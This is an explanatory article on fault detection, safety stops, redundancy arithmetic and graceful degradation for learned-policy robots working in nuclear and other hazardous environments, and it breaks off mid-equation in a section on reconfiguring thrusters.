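# Fault detection and graceful degradation in AI-controlled robots for hazardous settings

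## What can go wrong with a robot in a hazardous place

Fault detection means noticing, while a machine is running, that something in it has gone wrong. Graceful degradation means giving up functions or performance in planned steps as parts fail, instead of losing everything at once. Both matter most for robots in places that would harm a person, because nobody can walk over and fix them. Vitanov, Farkhatdinov and colleagues (2021) note in *A Suite of Robotic Solutions for Nuclear Waste Decommissioning* that the label "extreme environment" covers old nuclear sites, outer space, the deep sea and deep mines. A collapsed building poses much the same problem.

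Remote control is still common in this work. In a trial at Sellafield, the British nuclear site, a four-legged robot swabbed a mock-contaminated surface while software turned an operator's hand movements into commands for its arm, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield*. Increasingly, though, the controller is a learned policy, which is trained to map observations to actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy of this kind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes VLAs as converting vision and language input into motor control.

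In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success (Infobae, *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba*, 2026). The same month, the firm Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's general-purpose language model GPT-6.2 Astra on household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. A separate controller handled balance (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*).

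A simpler example is a tracked robot with an arm, inspecting a contaminated cell. A learned policy drives it, an operator watches from outside, and the robot's right drive motor is weakening.

### Fault, error and failure

The standard vocabulary comes from computing. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of the error. In the cell, for example, radiation could damage the motor driver, the circuit that feeds current to the robot's right motor (fault). The damaged circuit gives a wrong current reading, so the software's estimate of the motor's torque is wrong (error). The robot would then turn further than the software predicts and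 hit a pipe (failure).

The chain from fault to error to failure can stop at any stage. A fault can lie dormant until something activates it, and many errors never affect the robot's visible behavior. Feedback control hides many of them. For example, if the steering software corrects each drift to the right by driving the right track harder, the robot keeps moving straight while the motor gets worse. This helps the inspection but makes the fault harder to detect, because the drift, its most visible symptom, disappears until the motor reaches its limit.

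Engineers split the work of finding a fault into three jobs. Detection establishes that something is wrong, for example that the robot is not moving as its commands predict. Isolation finds which part is responsible, such as the right-hand motor rather than a slipping track or a bad gyroscope. Identification estimates how severe the fault is, such as a loss of a fifth of the motor's torque. Isolation is hard because faults spread, so the part with the symptom may not be the part that broke. Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues (2022) built monitoring for robots that move beds and trolleys around hospitals. In *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments*, they warn that a fault can pass from one component to others when the designers have modelled some operating state wrongly or not at all.

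A safe state is a condition of the robot and its surroundings in which risk stays acceptable without further action. For the tracked robot, that might mean standing still with the brakes on and the arm folded, provided nothing heavy hangs from the gripper. After a fault, a fail-safe robot goes to a safe state, while a fail-operational one continues the necessary functions, which here would mean driving out of the cell on a weak motor. Graceful degradation means keeping partial service when full service is no longer possible. Avižienis and colleagues describe degraded modes, such as slow, limited or emergency service, in which a system still offers a subset of what its users need. The tracked robot could give up speed first, then the use of its arm, and the ability to drive home last.

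### What the surroundings do to the machine

Ionising radiation alters the electrical properties of semiconductors, makes rubber seals brittle and changes the transparency of optical parts. It can also flip single bits in memory, and it speckles camera images. The speckling matters to any policy that steers by camera, because the images can get worse while every motor and circuit still works.

KUKA, which makes industrial robot arms, did not know whether its seven-jointed iiwa would run at all at the radiation levels of a nuclear waste store. In *Radiation Tolerance Testing Methodology of Robotic Manipulator Prior to Nuclear Waste Handling*, Zhang, Hutson and colleagues (2020) put an iiwa about 1.6 metres from a strong cobalt-60 source and had it move its tip repeatedly along the same one-minute arc. A diamond detector measured about 10 gray per hour at the tip. The gray is the unit of absorbed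 radiation dose, and 0.7 gray to the whole body is enough to cause radiation poisoning in a person. After about nine hours the researchers stopped the arm but left it in the beam, and it failed about seven and a half hours later, at a total dose of 164.55 gray. The radiation had destroyed an optical encoder, the sensor that reads a joint's angle, in the joint nearest the tip. The arm's software reported the encoder error, marked the joint's position as invalid and locked the arm, and restarting it did not help.

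Detection and the fail-safe response both worked on an ordinary commercial arm. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the standard safety features make a handling accident from a slowly failing system impossible, but one arm and one dead sensor are too little evidence for that claim. The part that failed was among the most closely monitored in the machine, because each joint of the iiwa has two encoders and the software compares them. The control box sat behind concrete outside the cell, whereas a mobile robot usually carries at least some of its electronics in with it. The dose also varied steeply along the arm, and the base joint received only 6.91 gray, so the test provides little evidence of how much radiation the same parts could withstand further up. There was little warning of the failure in the records. The researchers logged position and torque 100 times a second, and during the moving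 phase they found only a slight rise in the variability of one joint's control error. It was a different joint from the one that later failed, and they suspected an older defect.

Contact dose rates in stores for intermediate-level waste are generally 1 gray per hour or less. If total dose is what counts, the arm could work at the top of that range for about a week before reaching 164 gray. Inside JET, a British fusion machine now being taken apart, the rate could reach 3,000 gray per hour at the start of maintenance, according to Ingenia's *The robots hard at work in the UK’s most radioactive places*. At that rate, the arm would reach 164 gray in a little over three minutes. Engineers at JET run a cable from every motor and signal out to electronics in a safe area. Robots sent into the Fukushima reactors soon after the meltdowns were not designed for such levels, and failed. Where robots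 can survive the dose, Zhang and colleagues suggest tracking it joint by joint and replacing parts at about 75% of their known lifetime. To learn that lifetime, they would irradiate at least 20 samples of the weak component, because individual parts vary.

Tracks pick up contaminated dust and mud and can carry them into clean areas, even when the robot returns successfully. Heat is a problem in fusion plants, where components can exceed 220°C. Deep water crushes housings and floods sensors. In a mine or a leaking chemical plant, the robot can endanger its surroundings. A spark or a hot surface can ignite gas, and a short circuit that would only end an inspection elsewhere could cause an explosion. For the same reason, restarting a suspect motor there to see whether it recovers is a poor idea.

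Rock, water and thick concrete also block radio. A robot that runs on a large AI model can lose its controller when the link drops. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which adds delay even when the connection holds, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Google DeepMind also makes a smaller model, which it presents in *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* as a way to run locally where the network is slow or absent.

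A robot that fails in a hazardous place can be hard to reach for repair. Vitanov and colleagues write that some nuclear stores have no door or window, and one of their ground rules for nuclear robots is to prefer a tether to wireless control so that the crew can always get the robot back. Nick Sykes, who directs the UK Atomic Energy Authority's centre for remote handling, told Ingenia of two remedies for a stuck robot: fit twice as many motors as it needs, or tie a rope to it and drag it out.

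### How often robots break down in the field

The classic figures on robot reliability are about twenty years old. Carlson and Murphy (2003), in *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, followed 13 robots of seven models for two years and found a mean time between failures of 8 hours. Availability, the share of time in which a robot was fit for use, was below 50%. Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004), in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, used three years of records on 15 robots and found a mean time between failures of 24 hours and availability of 54%. The control system was the most common source of failures, at 32%. Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, combined ten studies of ground robots in search and rescue and in military use, and found mean times between failures of 6 to 20 hours. In one of those trials there were 35 failures in 32 days.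 The causes varied widely between studies, but short radio range and too little bandwidth for video were recurring ones.

If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, a robot with a mean time between failures of 24 hours has about an 85% chance of finishing a four-hour inspection without a failure, and one with a mean of 8 hours has about a 61% chance. That assumption is generous. Carlson and colleagues found that the time between failures varied so widely that they warned against using their means for prediction, and the hardware is long obsolete. The effect of a failure also depends on whether someone is nearby to repair the robot, and in a sealed cell nobody is. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) reports that crews could repair two thirds of the failures in one group of records on the spot, and that 94% of the failures in another study halted the task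 until somebody made the repair.

A newer and larger record covers 445 dives by Sentry, a robot submarine that works for about 12 hours at a stretch. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz had two language models classify the dive reports and settled the disagreements themselves. Something departed from the plan on 192 dives (43%). That is roughly one troubled dive for every 28 hours of operation, close to the 24-hour figure from 2004, although the two figures count different things, since Sentry's includes bad weather and planning mistakes. The outcomes were different, with only 24 of the troubled dives (one in eight) ending in an abort, often because the software on board or the operators found a way around the problem. All 421 dives that weren't aborted met their main goals. However, Sentry returns to a ship between dives, where technicians can work on it.

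### When nothing is broken

Sentry's record includes both flooded sensors and strong currents, which are different problems for fault detection. Internal faults occur in the robot's own hardware or software. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes some older Agility Robotics machines that occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position over time. Unsafe conditions outside, such as a gas leak or a floor about to give way, threaten even a robot with no faults, and the robot needs outward-facing sensors to detect them.

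Learned policies add a danger that belongs to neither group. When Fauna Robotics was teaching its robot to walk, the robot coped with almost every surface, but one very high-friction, textured carpet tripped it. No part had failed, and a carpet is not ordinarily a hazard. The robot had left its operating domain, the conditions for which its makers had designed and assured it. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, one could call the gap in its training a development fault that lay dormant until the carpet activated it, but sensors that measure electrical current or temperature would not have detected it. In the contaminated cell, a puddle that reflects the ceiling lights could likewise cause a policy that steers by camera to fail, even with both drive motors working properly.

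### Alarms and the time they leave

A monitor can fail to report a real fault or danger (a missed alarm) or report one that doesn't exist (a false alarm). Most monitors compare a number with a threshold, and moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when checks are frequent. A monitor that checks the right motor ten times a second makes 144,000 checks in a four-hour inspection, so a rate of one false alarm in 10,000 checks would produce about 14 of them. After that many, an operator may well ignore a real alarm.

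The obvious cure is to wait for several bad readings before raising the alarm, which lengthens the detection delay, the time between the onset of a problem and the alarm. How much delay is tolerable depends on a simple rule:

detection time + reaction time < time to harm

Reaction time covers everything after the alarm, including choosing a response, sending the command and physically carrying it out. Suppose a robot's tracks are half a metre apart, the left runs at 20 centimetres per second and the right at only 16, and nothing corrects the steering. The robot then turns right at 0.08 radians per second (the difference in speed divided by the distance between the tracks). Its centre drifts 30 centimetres sideways in about six and a half seconds, and its front corner gets there sooner. If a pipe runs 30 centimetres to the right and the monitor needs four seconds to be sure of the fault, at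 most two and a half seconds remain to react. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model in the humanoid test, pauses for seconds at a time before its next movement. A single pause could use up the whole margin.

The right-hand side of the rule is partly a matter of choice. If both tracks run at half speed, the robot follows the same curve but takes twice as long to reach the pipe. Slowing down at the first weak sign of trouble therefore gives more time to check whether the trouble is real.

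### Five views of what to do

Engineers who design protective stops want the robot to halt and let a person decide what to do next. They give the stop an integrity level, which rates how rarely it may fail dangerously. Specialists in fault diagnosis want software to identify which part has failed and how badly, then reconfigure the robot to keep going with the parts that still work. Advocates of runtime assurance let the AI control the robot only while its behaviour passes the checks of a simple, verified monitor, with an equally simple backup controller ready to take over. Many researchers in robot learning prefer to train the failure warning system as well, so that the robot learns from past runs to recognise when a failure is approaching. Others skip the diagnosis and build controllers that adapt directly to the damaged body, whichever part has failed.

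## The case for stopping and letting a person decide

Functional safety engineers design the guards, interlocks and emergency stops on factory machines. They would let a learned policy control the robot but keep a few simple safety functions separate from it. When one of these functions trips, the robot goes to a safe state and waits for the operator.

ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's nuclear regulator, gives a test for distinguishing a safety system from ordinary control. A safety system acts only when something has gone wrong, so removing it should leave normal work unchanged. By this test, a bumper that cuts motor power on contact is a safety system, but the software that steers the tracked robot around pipes is not, because the robot could not do its job without that software. ONR also very strongly prefers safety systems with a single purpose, since faults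 in any extra function can interfere with the safety function.

### From sensor to motor power

A safety function runs from a sensor through logic to an actuator. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, describe a simple one for a hypothetical robot that surveys a nuclear waste pond. Cat's whiskers surround the robot. When a whisker touches a wall, it presses a microswitch, which opens the contacts of a safety relay and cuts power to the propellers. The guard is too simple to steer the robot around obstacles, but engineers can work out how often it will fail.

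Everything the stop function depends on is part of it, including the power supply if losing power would disable the stop. Designers usually avoid this dependence on power by choosing a relay that needs current to stay closed, so a dead battery or a broken wire also stops the robot.

ZVEI's *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide from the German electrical industry's association, lists what engineers should write down before they build anything, including the triggering event, the response, the response time, the expected frequency of use and the behaviour when power fails. For the tracked robot, engineers might specify that when the bumper touches anything, in any operating mode, the robot cuts power to both tracks and applies the brakes within 0.2 seconds. At 20 centimetres per second, the robot covers 4 centimetres in that time, so the bumper needs at least that much give. ZVEI warns that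 mistakes in this specification carry through to everything based on it.

### Watchdogs and heartbeats

To detect a frozen computer, which a bumper cannot do, engineers use a watchdog, a timer that stops the robot unless the controller keeps resetting it with a regular message called a heartbeat. Suppose the controller sends a heartbeat every 100 milliseconds and the watchdog trips after 300 milliseconds of silence. The tracked robot travels about 6 centimetres between the last heartbeat and the trip, then further while it brakes. A watchdog on the operator's link also stops the robot this way when the radio drops out.

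A watchdog is of little use if the fault that freezes the controller also freezes the watchdog. IFA (2017), the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, therefore says the part that judges the test results should sit outside the channel being tested. It rejects a watchdog on the controller's own chip unless the chip meets special rules for separation.

Even a well-separated watchdog shows only that the controller is running. A policy that misclassifies a reflection as open floor can send every heartbeat on time while driving the robot into a pipe. Anderson and Dennis suggest using the watchdog timer to check that an avoidance manoeuvre has happened soon enough, and to trigger a complete stop if it hasn't.

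### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. *Stop Categories*, by the robot arm maker Universal Robots, describes how they apply to a robot. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the robot to a controlled halt and then removes power. A category 2 stop also brings the robot to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

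The best stop category depends on what the robot is doing. If the tracked robot is driving across a flat floor, category 0 is the simplest choice and has the fewest parts that can fail. If its arm is swinging a heavy lid, category 1 avoids a violent jerk. Category 2 lets the motors keep holding the lid up, but a fault in the motor controller could still move the arm.

Sources differ on when a category 2 stop is acceptable. *Stop Category*, from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules it out for any shutdown in the event of danger and reserves it for changes of operating mode. IFA, however, allows any of the three categories for a stop triggered by an automatic safeguard, provided that in category 2 the drive keeps monitoring that the motor stays still. IFA limits only the emergency stop to categories 0 and 1.

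The emergency stop is the red button that one person triggers by hand, according to Kollmorgen's *stop and emergency stop function*. IFA classes it as a complementary measure. It is for cases where the automatic safeguards have failed or someone has bypassed them, so it does not replace those safeguards. When a robot works in a sealed cell, the button is outside with the operator and its signal has to cross the cell walls. The button is dependable only if losing the signal link also stops the robot.

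### How rarely a stop may fail

Integrity levels quantify how dependable a safety function is. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL), and ISO 13849, for machinery, uses performance levels (PL). Both are based on dangerous failures, which leave the safety function unable to work. A relay that opens for no reason has failed safely in this sense, even if it strands the robot in the cell.

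The limits below come from ZVEI. The last column converts each upper limit into an average time to a dangerous failure, assuming constant use.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to failure at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| SIL 2 | below 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | below 10⁻⁷ | 1,142 years |
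| PL e | below 10⁻⁷ | 1,142 years |

The figure of 1,142 years makes more sense for a fleet, since no single machine will run that long. If a thousand robots ran around the clock and their stop functions failed at the limiting rate, one stop function would fail dangerously about every 14 months. Whole robots fail far more often. Those in the 2004 records broke down about once every 24 hours of use. A stop circuit can have a much lower failure rate because it has few parts and only their dangerous failures count.

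Designers choose a level under ISO 13849 by asking how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. These questions work for a press with an operator beside it but are less helpful for a robot alone in a cell, where the main danger may be a broken pipe that spreads contamination. ONR instead starts from the radiological harm a fault could cause with no safety system in place and how often that fault would occur.

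### Redundancy and its limits

The obvious way to make a stop more dependable is to add a redundant channel that can stop the robot by itself. Under ISO 13849's simplified method, a single untested channel can reach performance level (PL) c at most, and PL e requires a design in which no single fault disables the stop function.

Self-tests also help. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures they detect. Under ISO 13849, coverage is low if it is at least 60%, medium if at least 90% and high if at least 99%. If a channel has 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour and its tests detect 90% of them, 10⁻⁶ per hour remain undetected. IFA gives credit for a detected failure only if the machine then reaches a safe state in time.

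The undetected failures wait for a proof test, a periodic check meant to reveal them. Common-cause failures are harder to deal with, because one event, such as overheating or a power surge, disables both channels together. Engineers write their share of each channel's failures as β. Analog Devices' *When Two Isn't Better Than One* takes apart the formula in IEC 61508 for two channels, either of which can stop the machine. If all the dangerous failures are undetected and repair time is negligible, it reduces to:

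rate ≈ (1 − β)²λ²T + βλ

Here λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures in each channel and T is the time between proof tests. The first term covers channels that fail separately. A channel that fails at a random moment stays broken for half the test interval on average, so the chance that it has already failed is about λT/2. The remaining channel then fails at rate λ. Either channel can fail first, which doubles the product to λ²T, and the factor (1 − β)² excludes common-cause failures. The second term, βλ, is the rate of those common-cause failures.

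Suppose each channel has 10⁻⁶ undetected dangerous failures per hour and a yearly proof test (every 8,760 hours), and 5% of the failures have a common cause. Separate failures contribute 0.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and common causes 5 × 10⁻⁸, or 86% of the total. The total is 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is about 17 times lower than the rate for one channel and within the numerical limit for SIL 3 and PL e.

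Reducing the common-cause share would help more than testing more often. Testing every month instead of every year would lower the total only to 5.1 × 10⁻⁸, because proof testing does not reduce βλ. Halving the common-cause share would lower it to 3.3 × 10⁻⁸. Doubling the share to 10% would put the pair just over the 10⁻⁷ limit. The pair would still be about nine times better than a single channel, so IFA's statement that a share of 10% or more almost completely wipes out the benefit of redundancy is too harsh for these numbers.

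This arithmetic assumes that failure rates stay constant, as do the newer formulas in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026). In a radioactive cell, however, radiation damage accumulates, as it did in the KUKA arm, so electronics become more likely to fail with every hour of exposure. Two identical circuits side by side would receive similar doses and could fail at nearly the same time, long before the yearly test.

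The usual method of estimating β is also unreliable here. ISO 13849 has a checklist of eight countermeasures worth 100 points, and IFA equates the pass mark of 65 with a common-cause share of 2%. Protection against unfavourable environmental conditions earns only 10 points, so a design could pass without it, although other clauses require parts to withstand the conditions they will meet. Using different technology in the two channels earns 20 points and is probably worth more in a radioactive cell, because a mechanical switch can survive a dose that destroys a laser scanner's electronics.

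The actuator can matter more than the electronics. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through a pressure-protection system for a process plant, with three sensors, duplicated processors and two shut-off valves. Such a system rarely has to act, so the calculation gives its chance of failing each time it must, about 1 in 777. The valves account for 81% of that and the logic for less than 1%. The chance rises to 1 in 295 once the calculation allows for proof tests that miss some faults and for a larger share of common-cause failures among the sensors. The equivalent parts in a robot are its brakes and power contactors, so a better safety computer would do little for a robot with untested brakes.

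### A rule-based safety system for nuclear robots

In *Nuclear Inspection Case Study*, Taylor and Benjumea propose an arrangement of this kind for a small wheeled robot that photographs a room of radioactive material. One system navigates, while a physically separate safety system with its own redundancy checks for a short list of dangerous conditions. If it detects one, it follows rules that bring the robot to a safe state and keep it there.

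The prototype in *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) has a single rule, which is to stop immediately if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. When the laser scanner's nearest reading falls below that threshold, the safety program records the belief "too close", sends a stop command and then records the belief "stopped". A small piece of software between the navigation system and the wheels normally passes speed commands through unchanged, but replaces them with zero when a stop command arrives.

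The researchers checked the safety program with a model checker, which explores every path a program can take. They also proved that a model of the in-between software always outputs zero speed after a stop request. In a simulated waste store, the safety system tripped repeatedly, even after they had adjusted the route planner to keep the robot out of unsafe areas. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and it stopped every time.

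The proof covers less than the rule requires. The model checker could not handle explicit timing, so the researchers verified only that a program that records a belief that it is too close *eventually* records a belief that it has stopped. The program adds the second belief after sending the stop command, so the proof does not establish that the wheels have stopped turning. Timing is critical at this distance because a robot moving at 20 centimetres per second covers 5 centimetres in a quarter of a second.

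The prototype's two systems are also not as separate as the proposal requires. For convenience, the researchers ran both on the same hardware with the same laser scanner, so neither can detect an obstacle that the scanner misses. The robot also drives on when stop commands cease, so a crashed safety program would look the same as a clear path. A heartbeat signal from the safety program would be a simple fix. Driving on automatically also leaves out the person who is supposed to decide. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the shared hardware and the missing timing, and present the work as a proof of concept.

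Anderson and Dennis sketch a more capable version, in which the rules let the robot steer away or reverse instead of stopping. A learned image classifier and a conventional sensor both check for obstacles, and either can trigger the manoeuvre. They base the safety claim on the conventional sensor and the rules, because they consider a claim about the classifier infeasible. They think regulators could accept the whiskers immediately, but that the rule-based version would have to wait for better tools.

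### The operator's half

Once the robot has stopped, somebody has to choose between resuming, backing out and sending in help. For the protective response itself, ONR prefers engineered systems to human action where reasonably practicable. This division of labour makes sense because a relay can act in milliseconds, while a person may have several minutes to think once the robot is stationary.

The oldest form of human control is direct teleoperation, in which the operator commands every movement. *rrobo world first demonstrates the future of nuclear clean up* describes how engineers at Sellafield used a remotely controlled robot to carry out precise tasks inside two gloveboxes without breaking their containment. Newer systems leave more of the control to software. SecurityBrief UK reports on one that could take over low-level adjustments while the operator concentrates on the task. Its developers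 hope that users will eventually specify a result and let the software generate the commands. In shared autonomy, the person and the software control the same movement together. For example, the operator might steer the tracked robot while the software limits its speed near pipes.

Adjustable autonomy means changing how much the robot does for itself during a job. The tracked robot could drive between inspection points under its learned policy until a safety function stops it. The operator would then look through the cameras, reset the stop by hand and drive the robot out slowly. If the cause was harmless, the operator could hand control back to the policy instead. The manual reset prevents the robot from restarting just because a sensor reading has cleared.

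Hold-to-run control is a further safeguard in which the robot moves only while the operator keeps a switch pressed. Over a remote link, the pressed switch can generate the heartbeat, so losing the connection stops the robot just as releasing the switch does.

### Why its supporters trust it

The best argument for this view is that engineers can check the safety functions without understanding the AI. The stop uses only a few parts (the whiskers, switch and relay), and makers and industry databases publish failure rates for parts like these. If the operator replaces the learned policy, the calculation for the stop still holds, even if the new policy is far more capable or fails in a way nobody predicted. The new policy must not, however, make the robot move faster or carry heavier loads than the designers assumed.

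Simplicity also helps because a machine that needs all its parts is only as reliable as the product of their reliabilities. If each part has a 99.9% chance of surviving a job, a machine with 10 parts has a 99% chance, and one with 200 parts has an 82% chance. In *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, Brandt uses this point to argue against humanoids, and concludes that simple, specialised machines are easier to validate and to run safely. The calculation is correct, though Brandt is chief technology officer of Universal Robots, which sells such machines.

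The safety argument still depends partly on the AI. Anderson and Dennis point out that if the robot hits its guard too often, the parts wear out and the operator may start to ignore or disable it. They would therefore still need to show that the main controller avoids most collisions, a much weaker claim than that it avoids them all. A policy that keeps causing trips also undermines some of the reliability calculations. For a single channel with periodic self-tests, IFA normally wants the tests to run at least 100 times as often as the function has to act, and frequent trips reduce that margin. The failure rates also cover only random hardware faults, so a stop function that meets SIL 3 will not respond to a gas leak if the designers never considered one.

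This approach assumes that a safe state exists and that a person can act once the robot is in it. Both assumptions are reasonable for the tracked robot on a solid floor, with its arm folded and a working cable to the operator. They are less reasonable for a robot that stops where radiation keeps damaging it, or for a humanoid that needs power to stay upright. The operator also needs a working link, enough information to understand what happened, and a way to move or recover the robot before its stopped position becomes dangerous.

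## The case for diagnosing the fault and reconfiguring the robot

A protective stop halts the robot whatever the fault. If the tracked robot's right motor has lost a fifth of its torque, the robot stops in the radiation even though its left motor, brakes and cameras still work. Specialists in fault-tolerant control want software to find out which part is failing and how badly, then use what still works to finish the job or at least drive out. Sentry's record suggests this is often feasible, since seven in eight of its troubled dives did not end in an abort.

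Crestani, Godary-Dejean and Lapierre (2015), in *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Autonomous Mobile Robots*, distinguish passive methods from active ones. A passive method uses one controller that can tolerate some faults without a diagnosis, while an active method diagnoses the fault and then changes the controller. They argue that passive methods can cope with only a few faults. Active methods can cope with more, provided the diagnosis is right.

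### Comparing the robot with a model

Diagnosis starts with a prediction. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, so software can estimate how much current the right motor should draw at its present speed and load. Suppose the answer on the cell's flat floor is 2.0 amperes (A). A motor that produces a fifth less torque per ampere needs 2.0 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 A to do the same work. The difference between what the sensor reports and what the model predicts is the residual:

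r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k)

Here k is the sample number, y is the measured current and ŷ is the predicted current, so the residual is 0.5 A. The residual reveals the fault even while the steering software keeps the robot straight, because the extra effort shows up in the measured current.

Speed and position are harder to predict because they depend on what the robot has done so far. For these, engineers use an observer, a model that runs alongside the robot, receives the same commands and takes a small correction from the sensors at every sample. A very simple observer for the speed of one track is:

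x̂(k+1) = x̂(k) + u(k) + L·r(k)

Here, x̂ is the estimated speed, u is the change in speed that the motor command should produce, and L is the share of the latest residual that the observer corrects. A Kalman filter is an observer that calculates L from the amount of noise in the sensor and the model.

The correction keeps small modelling errors from accumulating, but too much correction makes the estimate follow the faulty motor. If the motor gains 0.1 centimetres per second less at each sample than the model predicts, the residual settles at 0.1/L. That is 0.5 centimetres per second when L is 0.2, but only 0.2 centimetres per second when L is 0.5, which may be too small to distinguish from noise.

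### Deciding when to raise the alarm

Even a healthy robot has residuals, because models are approximate and sensors are noisy. Visinsky, Walker and Cavallaro, in *Fault Detection and Fault Tolerance in Robotics*, ran into this problem in the early 1990s with a simulated four-link arm. If they set the threshold at the largest error in a fault-free run, a broken sensor could go undetected for several time steps, and by then the controller had acted on its readings. A frozen angle sensor is especially dangerous because the controller pushes harder and harder to correct an error that never shrinks in the readings, and the joint swings far off course.

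To remedy this, they compared the two sensors on each joint with each other instead of with the commanded angle. An unexpected load affects both sensors in much the same way, so their readings normally differ very little and the threshold can be much tighter.

Adding up the evidence over time also helps. The cumulative-sum test keeps a running score:

g(k) = max(0, g(k−1) + |r(k)| − ν)

The test raises an alarm when its score g reaches a limit h. It tolerates residuals up to an allowance ν. If a healthy motor's residual hovers around 0.1 A and ν is 0.3 A, g keeps falling back to zero. The weak motor's residual of 0.5 A adds 0.2 to g at every sample. With h = 2, the alarm comes after 10 samples, or one second at ten samples a second.

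For a steady fault, the delay is h/(|r| − ν) samples, rounded up. The table shows how ν and h affect the detector's response to the weak motor, a milder fault, and a harmless bump. In the bump, the robot climbs over a cable and the residual rises to 0.6 A for eight samples.

| ν | h | Weak motor (0.5 A) | Milder fault (0.35 A) | Cable (0.6 A, 8 samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | alarm after 7 samples | alarm after 14 | false alarm |
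| 0.3 | 2 | alarm after 10 | alarm after 40 | false alarm |
| 0.3 | 4 | alarm after 20 | alarm after 80 | no alarm |
| 0.4 | 2 | alarm after 20 | never | no alarm |

Raising either h or ν prevents the false alarm at the cable, and in this example both changes double the delay in detecting the weak motor. For the milder fault, a higher h only delays detection, whereas a higher ν makes the test miss any residual below ν. A higher h is usually the better choice for a motor that is decaying slowly. Neither change is a good choice for a frozen sensor that can throw an arm off course within a few samples, so the designers need a cleaner residual.

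### Finding the part that failed

One residual can detect a fault but seldom isolates it. Engineers therefore calculate several, each sensitive to different parts, and look at which ones react together. For the tracked robot, three comparisons might give these patterns:

| Fault | Right motor current against model | Turn rate, gyroscope against tracks | Turn rate, gyroscope against camera |
|---|---|---|---|
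| Weak right motor | reacts | | |
| Slipping right track | reacts | reacts | |
| Broken right speed sensor | reacts | reacts | |
| Faulty gyroscope | | reacts | reacts |
| Radiation speckle on the camera | | | reacts |

Each row is a fault signature. The weak motor has a unique signature because the gyroscope and the track sensors still give the same turning rate. A slipping track and a broken speed sensor share a signature, so the software needs another comparison to distinguish them. It could, for example, compare the speed sensor's reading with the speed implied by the voltage that the spinning motor generates. The two would differ only if the sensor were broken.

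Visinsky and colleagues had a similar problem when a joint's two sensors disagreed. The intuitive rule of trusting the sensor whose reading is closer to the commanded angle was right in only half of the situations they listed, because a moving joint can be heading back towards the value at which the broken sensor froze. Considering the direction of movement as well raised the share to three quarters. In the rest, either sensor could have been broken, so the software shut the joint down.

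Crestani and colleagues built a full signature table for a small indoor delivery robot. They listed 30 possible faults in its hardware and software. Most could be detected without a physical model. Timing checks covered 17, and nine more needed only a test of whether a value was plausible.

Their demonstration run, with some of the sensors simulated, shows how a diagnosis can go wrong. While dodging an unexpected obstacle in its path, the robot lost track of its position on the map. The map-based position then disagreed with the one calculated from the wheels. Either bad map-matching or slipping wheels could explain that, but the designers had assumed that slip was negligible over short distances indoors, so the software attributed the mismatch to map-matching and switched to the wheel-based position. This was so far from the old position that the robot seemed to have jumped backwards, and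 it called for help. An operator looked through the camera, found the obstacle and entered the correct position.

The assumption about slip was reasonable in an office corridor but would be a poor one in a muddy mine. If the residuals match no signature, Crestani and colleagues have the robot stop in a safe state, so even this approach needs a dependable way to stop.

### Working with the parts that are left

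The simplest form of reconfiguration is to switch to a spare. Visinsky and colleagues describe arms with two motors in each joint, so that one can take over if the other stalls or runs away. The healthy motor must first disconnect the failed one or overpower it. Spare motors also make the arm bigger, heavier and more expensive.

Computers are easier to duplicate. Marzwell and Tso, in *A Fault-Tolerant Intelligent Robotic Control System*, set out a design for space robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). An active computer and a standby exchange regular "heartbeat" signals, and the standby takes over if the active one's signals stop and a supervisor computer confirms the switch. The two run different programs, so a bug in one won't necessarily disable both. The active computer's program follows a path more accurately, but it fails in certain arm postures that the standby's program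 can handle. A test checks each output, for example that the next position is closer to the goal. Marzwell and Tso acknowledge that this test is a single point of failure.

A robot with more actuators than it strictly needs can redistribute the work. Take a robot submarine with two thrusters on each side, each pushing forward with 10 newtons and able to reach 15. The software describes the task as:

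B u = τ

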